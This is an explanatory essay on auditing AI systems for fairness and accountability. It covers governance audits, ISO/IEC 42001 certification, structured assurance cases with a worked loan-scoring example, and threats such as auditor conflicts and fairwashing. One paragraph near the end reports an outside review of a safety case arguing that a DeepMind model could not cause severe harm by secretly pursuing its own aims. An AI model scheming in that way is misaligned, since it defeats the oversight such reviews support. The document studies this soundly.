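Some gaps matter for fairness. The deactivation manual under 9.4 should cover data security, retention and leakage, and users' dependence on the model, but the list omits unequal treatment. An organisation that wants to stop using a model when its error rates diverge between groups will have to write that rule itself. Outcome 9.5 calls for "clear roles and responsibilities", but no process explicitly requires organisations to name the person accountable for each system. The feedback under 9.10 comes from "AI actors", whom AI Verify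 defines as those with an active role in a system's life, such as the organisations that deploy it. Claimants and job applicants do not obviously count, although the outcome also refers back to the fairness check on consulting affected communities.

### Getting beyond the paper

Regulators also start with documents. The ICO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Documentation and Evidence Request Index* lists what the UK's data protection regulator wants to see before its auditors visit. Much of it concerns the organisation itself: organisation charts, job descriptions, minutes, training materials, contracts and the data breach log. The index also includes plans and results for bias tests, records of trade-off decisions, and reports on how well human review works.

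An auditor can compare these documents to see whether test results led to decisions. If a bias test in March found a large gap, the gap should appear in the minutes for the following months, and a trade-off record should explain why managers accepted it or how they planned to reduce it. If the gap appears in neither, the result probably never reached anyone who could act on it.

Documents still give only the organisation's own account. Mökander recommends learning from safety audits, which compare what a business does with its policies and legal obligations. Safety auditors use interviews as well as checklists. At the benefits office, an auditor could ask several people separately who has the power to switch off the fraud model tonight. If the fraud and data teams each name the other, the model has no effective owner, even if the organisation chart shows one.

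Tracing real cases is a stronger check. The auditor, not the office, picks some decisions and finds out which version of the model produced each score, who reviewed it and why that person agreed. The auditor can then trace complaints and alerts from the day they arrived to whatever changed as a result. A reply to the claimant is not enough if nobody checked whether the same mistake affected other people.

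Suppose the office ignores 10% of complaints. A random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one ignored complaint, so an auditor can usually detect a careless procedure with even a small sample. But the sample gives only a rough estimate of the share of complaints ignored. If the auditor finds three among the 30, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

A lack of complaints is poor evidence that a procedure works. People cannot complain about a model if they do not know that an organisation used it on them, which was one weakness of New York's enforcement. An organisation with few complaints could run a drill by inserting a false fairness alert into the monitoring system and recording who responds and how quickly.

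### A framework that combines process and outcomes

Kim and colleagues built a framework for outside assessors that covers both an organisation's practices and the resulting system. It has four parts:

- **A responsibility matrix** sets out how much responsibility each group has at each stage of a system's life. The groups are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities. The stages run from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring it in use.
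- **An interview protocol** provides questions for each group. The assessor asks more about the stages for which that group is most responsible.
- **A maturity matrix** describes four levels of practice for each topic: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. The assessor gives separate ratings for process and outcome.
- **A report template** contains recommendations and one of four overall grades. The lowest means that the assessor did not have enough access to judge.

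The maturity matrix includes a topic on whether a system fits the way people already work. The process rating is "lagging" if the team never considered how staff do the task today. The outcome rating is "lagging" if the existing way of working is better than the AI system in every relevant respect. It makes sense to keep the ratings separate, because a team could consult staff thoroughly and still build something worse than the existing way of working. But the framework gives every topic equal weight, which seems a mistake when some failures inconvenience staff and others cause people to lose their homes.

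The researchers tried the framework on two real systems. At a large private firm, they interviewed four employees about a decommissioned tool for tagging business documents. At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which the agency was still testing.

The interviews revealed problems that a test of outputs would have missed. According to its leader, the document project began because the business was eager to show that it was doing something with AI, and there was little evidence that the idea was technically feasible. The team had not properly consulted the people meant to use the tool, and its designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an end user wanted concrete information about the model's effects but had no way to get it. This accountability problem affects fairness, because staff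 who never learn what happened to people cannot notice if some groups fared worse.

Both projects had also lost knowledge as staff changed. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and one interviewee struggled to answer questions about work done long before the interview. An auditor who arrives late may find that nobody remembers why the team made an important choice.

The researchers then interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance. Most considered the framework comprehensive, and they generally thought trained professionals could use it. Some warned that assessors might differ in skill or reach inconsistent judgements. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. Some pilot interviewees found the questions difficult, and an end user at the housing agency doubted that people seeking housing would understand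 them at all.

This evidence is useful but early. The researchers designed the maturity matrix using interviews about the document tool and then applied it to the same tool, so that pilot was partly a design exercise. The experts judged the framework after a ten-minute presentation. Neither pilot included interviews with affected communities. Most importantly, the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so the pilots did not really test the half of the framework that deals with outcomes. Some of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, a firm that sells AI assurance, which is another reason for an independent trial.

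### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An organisation that wants outside confirmation of its governance can ask a certification body to audit it against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers the organisation's *AI management system*, which is the set of policies, objectives and processes through which it provides, develops or uses AI.

AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 with Singapore's checks. The controls include an AI policy, assigned roles, a way to report concerns, impact assessments and the division of responsibilities with suppliers. The fairness checks correspond to broad controls on designing, validating and monitoring systems, and none of the control titles mentions fairness or bias.

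A certified organisation can therefore run an unfair system. Suppose the benefits office carefully follows its procedure for testing models. It finds the gap in false positive rates, a properly appointed committee accepts the gap, and someone records the reasons. An auditor might find nothing wrong with the management system, but claimants in group A would be no better off.

The certificate also applies only within a stated scope, which readers should check before relying on it. If a bank certifies the management system for its customer service chatbots, the certificate is not evidence of how the bank governs credit scoring.

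EU officials have criticised this organisational focus. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, observes that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights. For example, a biased hiring tool may pose little risk to an employer if rejected applicants never learn of the bias, but it is a serious risk to the applicants. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires, so the Commission requested a new standard.

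### Rules for the certifiers

A certificate is weak evidence if the certifier is incompetent or has an interest in the result. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. Accreditation bodies, which check the certifiers, can assess them against ISO/IEC 42006. ISO (2025) presents the standard as a way to make certification consistent and credible.

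The ISO/IEC (2025) final draft, from earlier that year, shows what this means in practice:

- **Independence:** a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may point out where they could improve but may not recommend a particular solution. Nor may it carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection".
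- **Competence:** the audit team must know the client's technical area, such as image recognition or fraud detection. One person need not know everything, as long as the team does.
- **Liability:** the certifier needs insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover.

These rules are in some respects stricter than New York's requirements for bias auditors, particularly on consultancy. But they do not remove the conflict of interest created when a company pays for its own audit and can choose a different certifier next time.

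The certificate is narrow, as the draft's note on liability confirms. The insurance covers damage from breaches of organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001 and is "not product liability". The certificate therefore does not mean that the certifier has vouched for a particular tool, such as one that rejected a job applicant.

Certificates of this kind normally last three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. This schedule may suit a management system that changes slowly, but a model's error rates could change considerably between audits. The standard does allow a product certification scheme, which follows separate rules in ISO/IEC 17065, to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The product scheme could then rely on the earlier audit for evidence about governance and concentrate on testing the product.

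### Principles that belong to both levels

Australia's guidance separates the organisational and system levels more clearly than most. The Australian Government's *The 10 guardrails*, from its earlier voluntary standard, says that a guardrail may contain organisational obligations to create processes, and system obligations for each use of AI. It adds that leaders cannot delegate or outsource accountability for using AI safely. The government's *Guidance for AI adoption*, which updated the standard in October 2025, keeps the two levels separate by applying governance frameworks, clear roles, a register of AI systems and supply chain accountability across the organisation, and other actions to a particular system and use.

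The register connects accountability and fairness. It is a single record for the whole organisation, and each entry lists the people accountable for a system, the standard it had to meet and its test results. An auditor could pick an entry, rerun the test and ask the people named what they did about the result.

Some principles make sense only if an assessor examines both levels. In a systematic review of research on ethics-based AI auditing, Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki found that authors define principles differently. Some emphasise processes and others outcomes, and some emphasise social questions and others technical ones. An assessor can avoid much of this confusion by splitting a principle into separate claims.

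| Principle | Claim about the organisation | Claim about the system in use |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | It has a policy on what to tell people about its use of AI | People receive the information and understand it |
| Contestability | Staff handle challenges and can order a remedy | A person can find out how to challenge a decision in time to do so |
| Human oversight | Reviewers are trained, independent and able to overrule the system | Reviewers catch the system's mistakes |

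**Transparency.** An organisation can meet one of AI Verify's transparency checks with a written policy on communicating with consumers. For another, which covers whether people know they are dealing with AI, it can interview test users after they have tried the system. If half of them think the chatbot is a person, the policy has failed, even if it is well written.

On contestability, the Australian guidance covers both a process for handling concerns and mechanisms in the system that let people understand and appeal decisions. A benefits office could have an excellent appeals team and still send letters that do not mention it. If the office translates its letters into only some languages, appealing may also be easier for some groups than for others.

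**Human oversight.** AI Verify recommends that reviewers be different people from those who train and deploy the model, and that organisations monitor how often staff override generative systems. The JRC wants standards to go further and produce verifiable results, including tests of whether oversight reduces risk. The benefits office could plant 50 wrong flags for each group among its caseworkers' files. If caseworkers caught 45 in group B but only 30 in group A, this check on accountability would also have produced a finding about fairness, namely that human review works less well for group A.

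Accountability also depends partly on the system. If the software does not record which model version produced a score, or whether a caseworker accepted it, even a conscientious manager cannot reconstruct the decision later. This is why AI Verify includes logging among its accountability checks.

### Accountability as an attribute of a system

Some frameworks list accountability as a quality of the AI system itself. The British *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* lists it as a quality attribute, alongside transparency and explainability, and defines it as clear responsibility for outcomes and decisions. A team assesses it by tracing who is responsible for decisions and reviewing governance. The US NIST framework also describes trustworthy systems as "accountable and transparent".

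Examining accountability one system at a time can reveal gaps that an assessment of a whole department could easily miss. For example, a department may have excellent governance for the twenty systems on its register but none for the spreadsheet model that a regional office built for itself.

Calling accountability an "attribute" of an AI system can mislead, because software cannot be held accountable. The evidence for it concerns people and procedures, so rerunning the model will not reproduce it. Assessors may also count the same evidence more than once. If five systems each receive a good accountability rating because the same committee supervises them, all five ratings rest on one piece of evidence, and a weakness in that committee would undermine them all.

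### Whether good governance makes systems fairer

The case for process-oriented audits rests largely on the belief that well-run organisations produce fairer systems. This is plausible, because someone has to look for a fairness gap before anyone can correct it, and whoever finds it needs a way to reach someone with the power to act. AI Verify, for example, recommends presenting fairness results to legal, product and ethics staff before a model goes live, which gives them a chance to object.

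There is little direct evidence that governance shapes how AI systems behave. Kim and colleagues call this a "widely accepted premise" and acknowledge that they do not try to establish a causal link. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* found that ethics audits tend to lack any measurement of success, so the companies carrying them out are unlikely to know whether they work. Mökander leaves it to academic researchers to find out how well auditing procedures work.

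Governance can also fail to improve anything. Mökander warns that safety audits may become a box-ticking exercise that wastes money and creates a false sense of security. Even a diligent committee may choose the wrong metric, work from biased labels or lack the data to detect a problem.

Amsterdam's tests and corrections did not make its model fair, and the city stopped using it. This suggests that good governance may be better at stopping an unfair system than at producing a fair one, though one city's experience is not enough to establish this.

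Comparing organisations as they are would not settle it either. Wealthy organisations may have both better governance and better data, so researchers could attribute to governance an improvement that came from the data. The comparison could also be biased in the other direction, because an office that tests twenty groups will usually report more gaps than one that tests two, even if its system is fairer. Researchers would need to apply the same outside fairness test to every organisation instead of relying on what each one reports.

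A convincing study would be large. Kim and colleagues suggest a randomised trial that follows organisations over time, with some using the assurance framework and others continuing as before. If 30% of systems in ordinary organisations exceed an agreed fairness tolerance and better governance would reduce this to 20%, researchers would need about 290 organisations in each group, with one system from each, for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They might get an answer sooner by measuring how long organisations take to correct a known gap, since governance should affect that more directly than it affects the fairness of a new model.

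## Combining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. Evidence of fairness, such as error rates, takes a very different form from evidence of accountability, such as committee minutes. Setting both out in one argument lets an assessor see which claims each piece of evidence supports and which claims have no support.

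The method comes from safety engineering. In 1988 an explosion destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and the public inquiry led the UK's offshore industry to adopt safety cases (Porter, Habli and colleagues, *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2023). In defence, aviation and healthcare, safety cases often inform the decision to approve a system for use.

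A case has five main parts:

- **Top claim:** what the author wants the reader to accept.
- **Context:** definitions and limits, such as who will use the system and where.
- **Sub-claims:** narrower claims that together support the top one.
- **Evidence:** test results, records or interviews that support a sub-claim.
- **Doubts:** reasons the argument might fail, which engineers call *defeaters*.

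In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe an in-progress assurance case for a computer model of air traffic over the UK. Their top claim is that the model is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. Six context entries define the claim's terms, including "sufficient accuracy". They also record their assumptions and reasons for choosing each metric. They use the case to identify the evidence they still need, and do not yet claim to have assured the model.

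*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why each doubt about an assurance argument matters, what it assumes and how much it could weaken the argument. An author who dismisses a doubt should explain why, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning.

### Two ways to argue about fairness

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York have extended the method from safety to ethical goals. They call their version Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) and offer a free online tool for building cases.

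In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) apply TEA to a tool that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. The top claim is that the tool is fair, and the sub-claims cover the period from the first design meeting to the tool's withdrawal. For example, the developers must justify their data and metrics, set thresholds for updating or withdrawing the tool, and show that someone qualified can start an update. Kaas and colleagues also consider fairness to doctors, who might have to monitor the tool without being given time for it.

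The paper acknowledges that the tool's developers used the default performance metrics in their statistics software, a choice that the assurance case would have to justify. Those metrics measure overall accuracy, so they would not reveal a gap between groups. The paper illustrates how to argue that a tool is fair, but it does not establish that this tool is fair because it reports no error rates by patient group.

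A second TEA example, in Burr, Arana and colleagues' *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (2024), concerns software that measures scarring in heart scans. Its argument has four strands: reducing bias, inclusive governance, equitable impact and non-discrimination. The evidence for non-discrimination includes training data in which 42% of patients were female. That removes one likely cause of unequal accuracy, but it doesn't measure how accurate the software is for women. Burr and colleagues call the case incomplete and say the team still needs to check accuracy for other protected characteristics.

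Porter and colleagues start from the broader claim that nobody affected by a system could reasonably reject its use. They consider fairness twice, first by treating discriminatory bias as a possible source of harm, alongside injury and loss of privacy, and then by asking whether the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected. In their example of a driverless taxi service, a model trained on unrepresentative data might endanger some pedestrians, which is a problem of bias. If disabled passengers cannot use the taxis, that is a problem of justice, even if the taxis drive perfectly.

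Porter and colleagues' pattern would help a bank decide whether to use a scoring system at all. They leave open how to measure discriminatory bias and how much of it to tolerate, so a tester needs a narrower claim. They also leave responsibility to a separate argument, so the pattern does not cover most of the evidence about accountability.

### A case for a loan-scoring system

Suppose a bank wants to assure a system that accepts or refuses loan applications. "The system is fair" is too vague to test, so the bank writes this top claim:

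> During 2027, when the bank uses version 3 of the system to decide online applications for personal loans of up to £10,000, the share of creditworthy applicants it refuses will differ by no more than 5 percentage points between women and men, and between disabled and non-disabled applicants.

The context defines a creditworthy applicant as one who would go a year without defaulting. It also records that the bank set the tolerance before running the test and that the case does not cover ethnicity.

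| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The metric suits the use | Consultation with applicants, list of rejected metrics | People the bank refused may not have taken part |
| Repayment records are a fair measure of creditworthiness | Comparison of interest rates and fees by group | Dearer loans may have caused some defaults |
| The system met the tolerance when tested | Results for 2025 applications | Applicants in 2027 may differ |
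| The bank will notice if a gap grows | Monitoring plan, response to a false alert | Defaults can take a year to appear |
| A named manager must act on a breach and is able to | Board resolution, supplier contract, practice shutdown | A shutdown costs money, so the manager may hesitate |

The bank's fairness metric compares wrong refusals because creditworthy applicants lose most from the system's mistakes. The bank rejected equal acceptance rates as the metric because the groups' default rates might differ. The second sub-claim resembles an example in the ICO's *Argument-based assurance cases*, that the outcome a model predicts does not reflect structural bias or discrimination. For example, if the bank had charged women more for the same loans, more of them might have defaulted as a result.

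**The test.** To learn what would have happened to refused applicants, the bank gave loans to a random fifth of them.

| 2025 applications | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Accepted by the system | 8,000 | 8,200 |
| Accepted and repaid | 7,600 | 7,790 |
| Refused by the system | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Refused, but given a control loan | 400 | 360 |
| Repaid the control loan | 240 | 198 |
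| Estimated creditworthy applicants refused | 1,200 | 990 |
| Share of creditworthy applicants refused | 13.6% | 11.3% |

For women, 60% of the control loans went well, which suggests that about 1,200 of the 2,000 women refused were creditworthy. An estimated 13.6% of all creditworthy women were therefore refused (1,200 / (7,600 + 1,200)). The gap between women and men is 2.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5, so the whole range lies within the tolerance.

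The result for disability is much less certain because only 400 applicants said they were disabled. The system accepted 300, of whom 285 repaid, and 12 of the 20 who received control loans repaid. The system refused an estimated 17% of creditworthy disabled applicants, compared with 12% of other creditworthy applicants. That gap of 5 points has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true figure could be zero or more than twice the tolerance.

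The bank will track refusal rates monthly and recalculate the rate of wrong refusals as repayment data arrives. If the gap between groups on either measure exceeds 5 percentage points, the head of lending must suspend the system within two working days and pass applications to loan officers. The officers may have biases of their own, so the bank should test their decisions too.

### Where evidence about the organisation helps

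The test covers 2025, but the claim is about 2027, and no measurement can establish in advance that the results will still hold. The bank therefore has to argue that it will use the same system on similar applicants, and that it will notice any change and respond. Most of the evidence for this argument concerns the organisation.

Organisational evidence also supports the test itself. A change log can show that the version tested is the version in use, and access records can show that nobody handpicked the applicants for control loans. Without such records, the 2.4-point gap might have come from a different model or a manipulated sample.

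But if the bank had made no control loans, it could not have used a committee, training course or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to find out how many creditworthy women it refused. The power to suspend the system makes a long period of unfairness less likely, but does not reduce the current gap.

A written explanation of the weakest sub-claim is more useful to a reader than a single confidence score for the whole case. If each of the five sub-claims had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 59%. However, the 90% would be a guess, and the sub-claims may not be independent, since one careless data team could undermine several of them. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any such calculation gives trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of these calculations usually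 offer an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment.

### What an assessor may conclude

Financial auditors have standard ways to report how far the evidence supports a claim, which an AI assessor can borrow.

| Conclusion | When it applies | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified opinion | The evidence supports the whole claim | Both gaps are clearly within 5 points |
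| Qualified opinion | The evidence supports the claim, with a stated exception | The gap by sex is within 5 points, but there is too little data on disability |
| Adverse opinion | The evidence contradicts the claim | The gap by sex is 9 points, give or take 2 |
| Refusal to conclude (disclaimer) | So much evidence is missing that no opinion is possible | The bank made no control loans |

Based on the figures above, the bank should receive a qualified opinion. A certificate would be a poor fit for this result because it normally states only that something meets a named standard. Someone who read it without the report would not learn about the problem with disability.

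Each opinion is a finding on stated criteria, so an assessor has to examine the criteria as well as the arithmetic. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance engagements other than audits of past financial information, requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. If the bank had chosen its tolerance after seeing the results, the criteria would not be neutral, and the assessor should object.

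Accountants also distinguish two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, they gather enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion low, and they state the conclusion positively, for example that in their opinion the gap was within 5 points. For *limited assurance*, they do less work, mainly asking questions and checking whether the figures look plausible. They then state the conclusion negatively, for example that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the gap exceeded 5 points.

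The negative wording of a limited assurance conclusion can sound more reassuring than it should, because an assessor who examines little evidence is unlikely to notice problems. For a system that decides thousands of loans, the test results should receive reasonable assurance, while limited assurance might be enough for the consultation records. The report should state which level applies to each part.

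### Threats to the conclusion

The bank chooses and pays its assessor, so an assessor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to give the bank the benefit of the doubt. The best evidence on this problem comes from outside AI. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were above it. In the experiment, some factories instead received randomly assigned auditors paid from a central pool, and other inspectors sometimes checked their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

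The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment achieved alone. Pollution also has a legal limit, and a second inspector can repeat the reading, whereas a fairness assessor must judge whether the metric is right. The experiment is still a strong argument for letting a regulator assign the assessor.

**Narrow scope.** The loan case covers only people who apply online. If the bank advertised its loans mainly to men, many creditworthy women would never apply, and the system could still pass. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 publications on auditing AI systems as a whole. It cites research finding that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI assess the model, while only 3% assess the full system. It contrasts this with aerospace, where faults in a whole system require tests of the whole system.

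Owners can make an unfair system look fair, which researchers call *fairwashing*. For example, an owner can show the assessor a simple explanation that imitates the system's decisions but leaves out the unfair reason for them. Kaas and colleagues warn that some explanation methods can mask unfair predictions, and that owners can game fairness metrics by selecting people from certain groups just to meet the target.

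An owner can also alter the data. Suppose someone at the bank deletes 60 women who repaid their control loans, claiming that the records are duplicates. The file then lists 340 women, of whom 180 repaid, and the gap between women and men falls from 2.4 points to about 1. An assessor giving limited assurance would probably miss this, but one who compared the file with the bank's loan ledger would find 60 loans missing from the file.

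### Proposed remedies

*Accreditation* would require individual assessors to prove their competence and impartiality to an outside body. It could exclude people who do not understand control samples or margins of error. Kim and colleagues describe the processes for training and accrediting AI auditors as nascent, so they have no long track record. Accreditation also leaves the financial incentive in place unless the accrediting body investigates complaints and can remove an assessor.

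*Access rights* would let the assessor take records directly from the bank's systems instead of accepting a prepared file. Davis and colleagues found that access to information and resources strongly influences how people design audits. Amsterdam's openness about its welfare model is some evidence that access helps, because it let outsiders discover that correcting one gap had widened another.

Public registers would make it harder to hide a bad result. If the bank had to register each assessment before starting it, it could not quietly dismiss a critical assessor and hire a more lenient one. New York has no such register, but the audits that researchers found there still revealed serious defects, which suggests that even incomplete publication helps.

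### Whether a structured argument invites confirmation bias

People who write an assurance case set out to support a claim, so they may look for evidence that fits it and overlook the rest. The standard warning is the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the official reviewer, Charles Haddon-Cave, who found that its safety case "missed the key dangers" and was essentially a paperwork exercise. Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, makes confirmation bias one of her main objections. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some other criticisms of safety cases but call this one credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

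Burr and colleagues accept that assurance cases usually argue for only one side, but they say that publishing the argument exposes it to criticism, so readers are more likely to notice if a case is unconvincing or incomplete. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) goes further and makes a documented search for doubts part of the case. It also recommends a *counter-case*, which argues that the top claim is false.

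A counter-case for the loan system would be that it almost certainly refuses creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, since the whole margin of error for the gap lies above zero. If women had faced the men's rate, the system would have wrongly refused about 210 fewer of them in 2025. Describing the gap as "within tolerance" is accurate but leaves out these refusals, and a reader might reasonably decide that the 5-point tolerance was too generous.

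*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives some evidence that outsiders can find such gaps. Google DeepMind had published an argument that one of its models was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They found problems that could all occur in the loan bank's case too. The DeepMind case did not define "severe harm", explain which parts of Google would use the model, or justify how long the conclusion would remain valid, and it left some doubts unresolved.

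The reply is therefore sound when the case is public and capable people have the time and independence to challenge it. DeepMind's reviewers needed about four months of work in total, and few people would do that much unpaid for an ordinary lender. If only the bank and its chosen assessor read the case, its neat structure may make a weak argument look thorough.

### Keeping the case up to date

An assurance case may become wrong within months of being written. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that occasional audits based on documents cannot keep up with AI agents that act on their own and change quickly. They propose *continuous assurance*, modelled on cybersecurity, where companies monitor their defences constantly. Software gathers evidence from different tools, converts each result to a pass or a fail, and combines the results into a current status for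 each claim, system and organisation.

Lupo and colleagues compared thirteen existing frameworks and found that they centred on documents and had too little automation and continuous monitoring. Their own framework reached the level they call "posture-ready", but on a benchmark they designed themselves. They also mapped Australia's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. This shows that the method can work on a real product, but not that it makes the product fairer.

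The bank could automate part of its case cheaply. If the version in use no longer matched the version tested, software could immediately mark the test evidence as out of date and alert the head of lending. Software could also update the sub-claim about refusal rates each month. Wrong refusals would still take up to a year to measure, however often the software checked. Some evidence doesn't fit a pass or fail. The disability result is neither, and a status page that showed it as a pass would mislead everyone who relied on it. People need to reconsider the choice of metric, perhaps once a year and whenever applicants' complaints suggest the bank is measuring the wrong thing.
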